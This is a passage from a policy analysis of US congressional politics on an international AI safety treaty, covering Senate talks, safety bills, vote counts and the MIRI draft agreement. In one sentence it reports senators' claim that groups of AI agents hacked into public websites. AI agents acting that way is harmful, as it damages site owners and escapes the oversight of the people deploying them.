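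Rules for reporting dangerous incidents might pass this test, because Banks thought the government might need them whatever China did. A mutual pause would almost certainly fail it, because he would not want the United States to stop alone. Verification also matters less under this test, because an American policy that is worthwhile by itself keeps most of its value if China breaks its promise. The Democrats' letter relied on verification to make a larger bargain safe. This is the main disagreement between Banks and the seventeen senators, who share much of his concern about losing control of AI.

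The letter gives only one senator's view, and Republican leaders were if anything less interested in an agreement. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race the United States was winning. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the country would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium. He also thought industry warnings about human extinction were overstated.

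### What the Washington summit produced

On 26 September, at the end of a three-day summit between Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

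The channel gives the governments a way to talk after something has gone wrong. It is not a binding agreement, Congress had no vote on it, and it includes none of the standards for testing or human control that the seventeen senators wanted. It probably passes Banks's test, since the United States would want to know about a dangerous incident even if China did not always report honestly.

The Trump-Xi summit divided the Senate, but mostly over subjects other than AI. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports that Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised Trump and Xi for working constructively, while Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store" on trade. Jeff Merkley, also an Oregon Democrat, complained that Republicans had blocked his resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad. Daines said that the United States had to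 keep its lead in AI, but neither he nor the Democrats quoted took a position on an AI agreement. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how senators would vote on one, though it suggests that a deal with China could draw attacks over trade and human rights, whatever its terms on AI.

On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House said in early December that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord shows that Trump would accept some safety measures, though two weeks before signing it he had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But no other government is a party to it, and it did not need approval from Congress.

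### Agreement on keeping ahead of China

Members of both parties have found it much easier to agree on competing with China. At a hearing in June 2026 they backed keeping the American lead in AI, as Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported. Several bills would turn that view into law:

- Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants advanced chips to carry a mechanism that reports their location, so that the government can catch buyers who divert them to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March by 42 to 0.
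- Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and two other senators to stop allied countries from selling chipmaking equipment to adversaries.
- Ricketts and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, proposed a fund of $500 million to help allied governments buy American technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026).

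Republicans agreed to include the first two measures in the annual defense bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), but the bill stalled until after the elections. Industry groups lobbied against both measures, arguing that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products.

The Ricketts–Schumer bill would require the Commerce and State departments to work with allied supplier countries on common controls, and would apply American rules to those countries' companies if the countries refused. Both parties therefore accept some international coordination on AI when it is directed at China. Cotton proposed chip tracking for a different purpose, but it could also be useful to an agreement that limited computing power, because inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

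Senators from both parties have also sponsored a resolution of principle on AI, but it does not ask for an international agreement. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Cotton introduced it in November 2025. The resolution, *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States' advantage*, calls for the United States to achieve and maintain "artificial intelligence dominance". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, were cosponsors, according to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee on 6 November, and Congress Docket's *S.Res. 490* (2025) lists no action on it since.

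A member of Congress can support both these measures and an agreement. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts signed Van Hollen's letter the same day she stood beside Schumer to demand tighter controls on chips. In November she and Banks asked Congress to put such controls in the defense bill. Warren seems to think the United States can tighten controls while it negotiates, much as American presidents built weapons while they negotiated with the Soviet Union. But China's government has objected strongly to the controls, so passing them could make an agreement harder to reach.

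### Safety bills with sponsors from both parties

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the warnings revived several domestic safety bills within a week. Most of the bills had sponsors from both parties, unlike the Sanders–Casar ban.

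| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation program | Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
| Kill switch | Ted Lieu (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Powerful models must have an off switch; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Too little support for a floor vote |
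| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), Jay Obernolte (R-California) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development | House committee chair said it would not advance |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I-Vermont), Casar (D-Texas) | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development | Newly unveiled |

Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that groups of AI agents had already hacked into public websites, and that the industry's own tests were not enough. Hawley said the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". Banks had suggested something similar in May, when he asked how far the government could rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. A Republican could therefore support mandatory testing at home and still distrust any promise China made.

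Members kept working on proposals after the election. Trahan and Obernolte published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Developers with annual revenue above $5 billion would have to submit to outside evaluations, and the office could order them to correct serious risks. On 19 November Jacobs, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs had signed the House letter on talks with China two months earlier. A bipartisan House caucus of more than two dozen members was looking for common ground among the proposals.

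*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, gives these details and notes that none of the proposals had reached a floor vote. Two-party sponsorship by itself is weak evidence of support, because it requires only one willing member from each party. The 42 votes in the Foreign Affairs Committee for tracking chips are better evidence.

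### Why the Senate talks stalled

The most promising negotiations were in the Senate, where John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, had been working on a bill with Klobuchar. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was also involved. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one idea under discussion, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

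By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that his committee could not take it up until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Senators disagreed first about how strict the rules should be. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Republicans generally wanted the industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he still thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves and Congress could then write some of their rules into law.

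They also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). Cantwell would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. The FRONTIER Act had already lost support among some Democrats and safety advocates because of preemption. The two disputes were connected, because a state with strict rules would lose more from a weak federal law than from a strong one.

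Cantwell gave comments to the Thune–Klobuchar negotiators but was not part of the negotiations (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). She publicly criticized their approach on 9 September, before anyone had introduced a bill (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Her position was a little like Vandenberg's when he first protested against the relief agreement in 1943. It is unclear whether including her would have produced a bill, since she objected to the substance of their approach.

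Faisal mainly blames committees competing for control of the subject. That rivalry probably slowed the House bills, but it explains the failure of the Senate talks less well, since Cruz chaired the committee that would have handled the bill and supported the negotiations. The talks seem to have failed more from a disagreement over policy, made worse by an approaching election and a hostile president. Trump had written on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Thune had little reason to force Republican senators to contradict him before the midterms.

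Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to avoid the negotiations by asking the Senate on 29 September to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). There was no roll call, so the objection does not show how many other Republicans opposed the bill. The Senate then left Washington until after the election. Johnson had already decided that the House would not act before its own recess, although some House Democrats wanted him to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

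### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November and will take control in January 2027. According to McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, AI will be one of their priorities, but the administration will strongly oppose them. Faisal expects the new committee chairs to favor stricter oversight. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to put AI safety on the agenda from the first day.

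Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance for light regulation that Trump might sign. Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so a safety law that Trump opposed would face the same threshold in the Senate as a treaty. Most bills first need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

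The new majorities will have less influence over an international agreement than over a domestic law. They can hold hearings, pass resolutions supporting an agreement and fund government studies of how it might work, but only the president can negotiate one. The seventeen senators who wrote to Trump in September will still have to persuade him.

In September Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, filed a resolution to create a Senate select committee on AI, with the power to demand testimony and documents from company executives. He argued that the existing committees could not keep up with the technology. The Senate can create such a committee without the House or the president. Lieu has privately suggested a similar bipartisan committee to House Democratic leaders. An AI treaty would still go to the Foreign Relations Committee, but senators on a select committee could study verification and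 question the companies before there was a treaty to judge.

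## What a prepared AI treaty would need from Congress

A prepared AI treaty is an international agreement that governments draft before a crisis so that they can adopt it quickly. Researchers outside government have already written drafts, but Congress has made no comparable preparations. The amount of work Congress would have to do depends partly on the agreement's legal form, because some forms need the votes of 67 senators and others need no vote.

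### Four legal forms

A president can commit the United States to an agreement on AI in four ways.

| Form | Votes needed | How a later president could leave | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | By giving the notice the treaty requires | The full text, for the Senate's approval |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Probably by notice, but the law approving it remains | The full text, for both chambers' approval |
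| Executive agreement | None | By notice, without Congress | A monthly report with the text and legal authority |
| Non-binding commitment | None | At any time, without breaking a legal obligation | The same report, with large exceptions |

The Constitution has no rule about withdrawing from treaties, and presidents have generally withdrawn without asking the Senate. The United States left the INF treaty in 2019, although the treaty had no expiry date. But in December 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar rule to an AI treaty, though no court has decided whether such a rule would bind a president.

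A president can base an executive agreement on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The president's constitutional powers alone might be enough for a hotline with China, but making it a crime to train a large model would take an act of Congress.

Congress has tried to keep track of agreements it doesn't vote on. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, amended in 2022, the State Department must send the text of new agreements to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every month. The requirement now includes non-binding commitments that are likely to affect foreign policy significantly, or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee requests in writing. The Act excludes non-binding commitments made under military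 or intelligence authority, and this exclusion could cover some of the most important commitments on AI.

The department often reports late. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026, Cato Institute) cites a government audit of 311 agreements and non-binding commitments. Nearly a third reached Congress late, one of them almost five months after it became final. With a delay that long, Congress might not see an emergency AI agreement until after the emergency was over.

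Some senators object to letting the president decide whether an international agreement needs the Senate's consent. The No Climate Treaties Act, introduced in January 2026, would require that consent before the United States joins or rejoins any international climate agreement. The bill has 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026). Vandenberg made much the same complaint about the relief agreement in 1943. If a president joined an AI agreement without a Senate vote, some Republicans might oppose it even if they liked its terms.

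### Counting the votes

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two held by senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Republicans will have the other 44. In the House, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 seats by 4 December, with two races undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

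The table assumes that every member votes.

| Vote | Needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Republicans needed if five Democrats defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 16 |
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 9 |
| Ordinary majority in the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 16 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 30 | 35 |

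If every Democrat voted for the treaty, it would need eleven Republican votes, a quarter of the Senate's Republicans. If five Democrats defected, it would need sixteen, more than a third. Five defections are quite possible, since several of the new Democratic senators come from Republican-leaning states. New START won 13 Republican votes in 2010, which would be enough now if no more than two Democrats defected, but the disabilities convention won only eight, which would not be enough. No Republican signed the September letter asking Trump for an agreement with China, so a treaty would start with almost no Republican support.

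A joint resolution would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. On 1 December 2026, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the filibuster. Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, expects the filibuster to survive into the new Congress. Senators can filibuster a treaty too, but a treaty with 67 supporters has more than enough votes to end debate.

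With a joint resolution, a president therefore does not need to find seven more Republicans. But it would start a quarrel over the Senate's powers, which could lose some of the votes the president already had. The advantage is also smaller if the agreement needs lasting support, because a later Congress can repeal a law that passed narrowly.

All these numbers assume a president who wants an agreement, because Congress can't negotiate one itself.

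### What a draft would ask senators to accept

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, is the most detailed draft considered here. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training any new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require advance permission for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the proposed maximum.

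An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

Scher and colleagues want governments to have a text ready when political will appears, but they pay little attention to how a legislature would approve it. The closing articles of their draft cover amendments, withdrawal and duration, with no procedure for ratification. Their list of steps that governments could take today includes hotlines with China and research on monitoring chips, but not preparing Congress.

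Several of the draft's provisions would cause trouble in the Senate:

- Amendments would take effect as soon as the members of an executive council agreed. At first those members would be the United States and China, so a president could accept a major change to the treaty without asking the Senate again.
- American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run above the lower limit, in writing and at the site. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a model.
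- A country could use cyberattacks or military strikes, as a last resort, to stop another from building superintelligence.
- A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice, and either hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them unusable.

The provision on military strikes would reopen a question that troubled senators in 1919 and 1945, whether a treaty could take the country to war without a vote of Congress. Scher and colleagues justify the provision partly by Article 51 of the UN Charter, the self-defense clause that the American delegation helped write at San Francisco. Their draft permits strikes but does not require them, so it creates no duty like the one in Article X of the League Covenant. But a president might still cite it as authority to attack without asking Congress, as Truman cited the Security Council in 1950. The Senate could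 prevent this by stating in its resolution of ratification that the treaty gives the president no new power to use force.

Senators might also notice that China could block some inspections of its own territory, because a challenge inspection, a search of a site that one country suspects, would need the consent of the whole executive council. Senators raised a similar problem in 1944, when they asked Hull whether the Soviet Union could veto action against its own aggression. The draft partly makes up for China's veto with permanent monitoring of declared sites and each country's own intelligence. A senator who distrusted China would probably still want a right to inspect that China could not veto.

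### What would have to exist before a crisis

The Senate approved the Charter 22 months after the House passed the Fulbright resolution, whereas an AI crisis might last only weeks. But the formal part of the approval took only 26 days, from when Truman presented the text on 2 July 1945 to the Senate's vote.

The Senate's rules allow it to move faster than that. After the committee reports a treaty, the Senate must wait one day before considering it, and another day between considering the text and the resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators can waive both waits by unanimous consent. Once they vote to end debate on the resolution, they have at most 30 more hours to consider it. A few determined opponents could therefore delay a treaty with 67 supporters by days, but probably not by months. Most of the 22 months went into finding out what senators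 would accept, and for an AI treaty, that work would have to happen in advance.

| Preparation | Closest example from the 1940s | Who could begin it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of principle | Fulbright and Connally resolutions | Either chamber |
| Group from both parties with access to the draft | Committee of Eight | Congressional leaders and the president |
| Agreement on legal form | Compromise over UNRRA | Congressional leaders and the president |
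| Legislators in the delegation | San Francisco delegation | The president |
| Law on inspections | United Nations Participation Act | Congress, subject to a veto |

A resolution of principle would be the easiest to start, but deciding how specific to make it would be hard. The Connally resolution won 85 votes partly because it left the terms open. China's government would learn very little from an equally vague resolution on AI. The Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate was specific, but negotiators accepted terms that did not meet its conditions. A useful AI resolution might endorse limits on the largest training runs if China accepted the same limits and inspections. It would need well over 67 votes, since some supporters would drop out once they saw the treaty's text.

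The group with access to the draft should include Republicans who doubt the idea. Jim Banks, for example, shares some of the concern about losing control of AI but rejects agreements modeled on arms control. Negotiators would learn more from his accepting a text than from another endorsement by Van Hollen. Members would need classified material because the case for verification depends on what American intelligence agencies can detect in China. They would also need the chance to change the draft, which Vandenberg had in 1943 and the senators at the White House in August 1919 did not.

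Unlike the Charter, a prepared treaty might wait for years, and some senators who know the draft would leave office in the meantime. Democrats took nine Republican Senate seats in 2026 alone. The group would need new members after each election. A resolution from 2027 would also be weak evidence of what the Senate would accept in 2033, by which time every seat would have been up for election.

### Settling the form and the inspections early

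The president and congressional leaders could save the most time by agreeing on the legal form before an emergency. They have at least three ways to shorten the final step.

The Senate could approve a short treaty in advance and let the president settle the technical limits later by executive agreement. A 1957 Supreme Court decision gives this some support. The Court upheld an executive agreement with Japan about criminal charges against American troops there, partly because senators had known about the plan when they approved the underlying security treaty. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way if they had not known. So the Senate would need to see the planned limits along with the treaty. China would also have to accept the basic treaty before the crisis, and 67 senators would have to support it when fewer people were frightened.

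Alternatively, Congress could pass a law authorizing the president to join any AI agreement that met certain conditions. The law could include a waiting period so members could read the agreement before it took effect. Nixon recommends wider use of such periods. But they give Congress little power to stop a president. Since a Supreme Court ruling in the 1980s, Congress can no longer cancel an executive action by a vote of one or both chambers alone. It would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Members might reasonably see the original authorization as giving the president unchecked authority.

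Congress could instead promise only a quick vote, as it has for trade agreements at various times since 1974 under laws that limit debate and forbid amendments. This would take longer than advance approval but would let members judge the final text. Of the three options, it seems the most likely to satisfy senators who worry about losing their role.

Choosing legislators for the delegation takes less preparation. The leaders of both parties could agree on names while the draft was still private, preferably including members of the group that had studied it. The delegation should include House members, as it did at San Francisco, because the House would vote on money and inspections whatever form the agreement took.

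The inspection law would take the most work. Under the MIRI draft, each country would create or empower an agency to enforce the restrictions on research and pass any laws needed to punish violations. Companies would have to hand over their code and data for review before large training runs. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft covers groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the law would reach many universities and smaller firms as well as the largest AI companies.

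Congress would have to pass a law specifying who could enter private property, when they would need a warrant, and how they would protect trade secrets. This can take a long time. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law carrying it out until October 1998. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would start on the first day for the largest data centers, by the tenth day for those with more than 1,000 chips, and by the hundredth day for those with more than 100. Governments would also be expected to be tracking the larger sites before the agreement begins.

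Congress could pass the law early and have it take effect only when an agreement did. Companies would know what to expect but wouldn't have to admit foreign inspectors until then. The chip-tracking bills that members of both parties already support could do some of what the law would need to do.

### The case against a treaty

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, oppose any binding limits on AI. They think talks about safety are sensible but that the United States would be foolish to "tie its own hands". They argue that the country leads the world in AI and that rivals would use any limits on American companies to catch up or get ahead.

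Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, but they think this is worthwhile because racing toward superintelligence could kill everyone. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. McBride and Thierer disagree mainly about the size of the danger, and doubt that AI is likely even to create new threats from weapons of mass destruction. A senator who agrees with them has no reason to give up the lead, even if the inspections are well designed.

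McBride and Thierer also expect authoritarian governments to cheat when their security is at stake. Scher and colleagues expect this too, which is why much of their draft concerns verification. They point out that training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips, and that large data centers use so much power and give off so much heat that satellites can find them. This answers the concern well for large data centers but less well for research, since a few people with ordinary computers might find a way to train powerful models with much less computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying the research ban would be difficult.

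The risk to company secrets may be the most serious objection in Congress. McBride and Thierer think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, and that neither companies nor governments would grant it. The MIRI draft would have inspectors review this material under supervision and forbid them to take data away, but it still lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks. Inspectors could remember ideas they had seen without copying any files. Some of those inspectors would be officials from the country American companies compete with most.

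McBride and Thierer doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means. The MIRI draft mostly avoids those words by using counts of arithmetic operations instead, but its research ban still depends on judging what would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence. McBride and Thierer also fear that limits on AI could restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. Scher and colleagues cite the secrecy rules for nuclear research as a precedent, but acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether those rules are constitutional. Senate approval of a treaty would not settle the question, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

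### What has changed since 1945

The Soviet Union was still an ally when the Senate approved the Charter, whereas China would be a rival from the start. A treaty would still be possible, as the INF treaty with the Soviet Union showed. But senators would demand stronger proof of compliance than they did from the Allies, and they would probably reject an agreement that relied on China's good faith.

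Companies also have more at stake than they did with the Charter, which did not require any American business to open its buildings or stop developing a product. In 2026, industry groups lobbied against even tracking where chips go. The threat of trade sanctions gave American chemical companies a reason to want the chemical weapons treaty. The MIRI draft would similarly deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, but this is less of a threat to the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

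Divided government affects laws and treaties differently. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the inspection law would need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. But if he negotiated a treaty himself, a Democratic Senate might be an advantage. Most Democrats would probably support limits on AI, and he would need 11 votes from his own party, whereas a Democratic president would need them from the opposition. Reagan was in a similar position when he brought the INF treaty to a Democratic Senate. However, Trump has shown no interest in such an agreement.

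Vague wording would also be harder to use in an AI treaty. In 1945 senators with opposite views about American troops could all vote for the Charter because it left the details to later agreements. Inspectors can't check a vague limit on AI, and Scher and colleagues prefer numbers partly because they prevent arguments about what a treaty means. But a number also shows each company and senator exactly what they would lose.

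Negotiators could still leave some details until later. Scher and colleagues suggest moving many of the numbers into annexes, and note that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements with each country. This might win votes, but the Charter also left the supply of troops to later agreements, under Article 43, and no country ever concluded one. If senators approved an AI treaty that left inspections for later, they might never get a treaty that anyone could verify.
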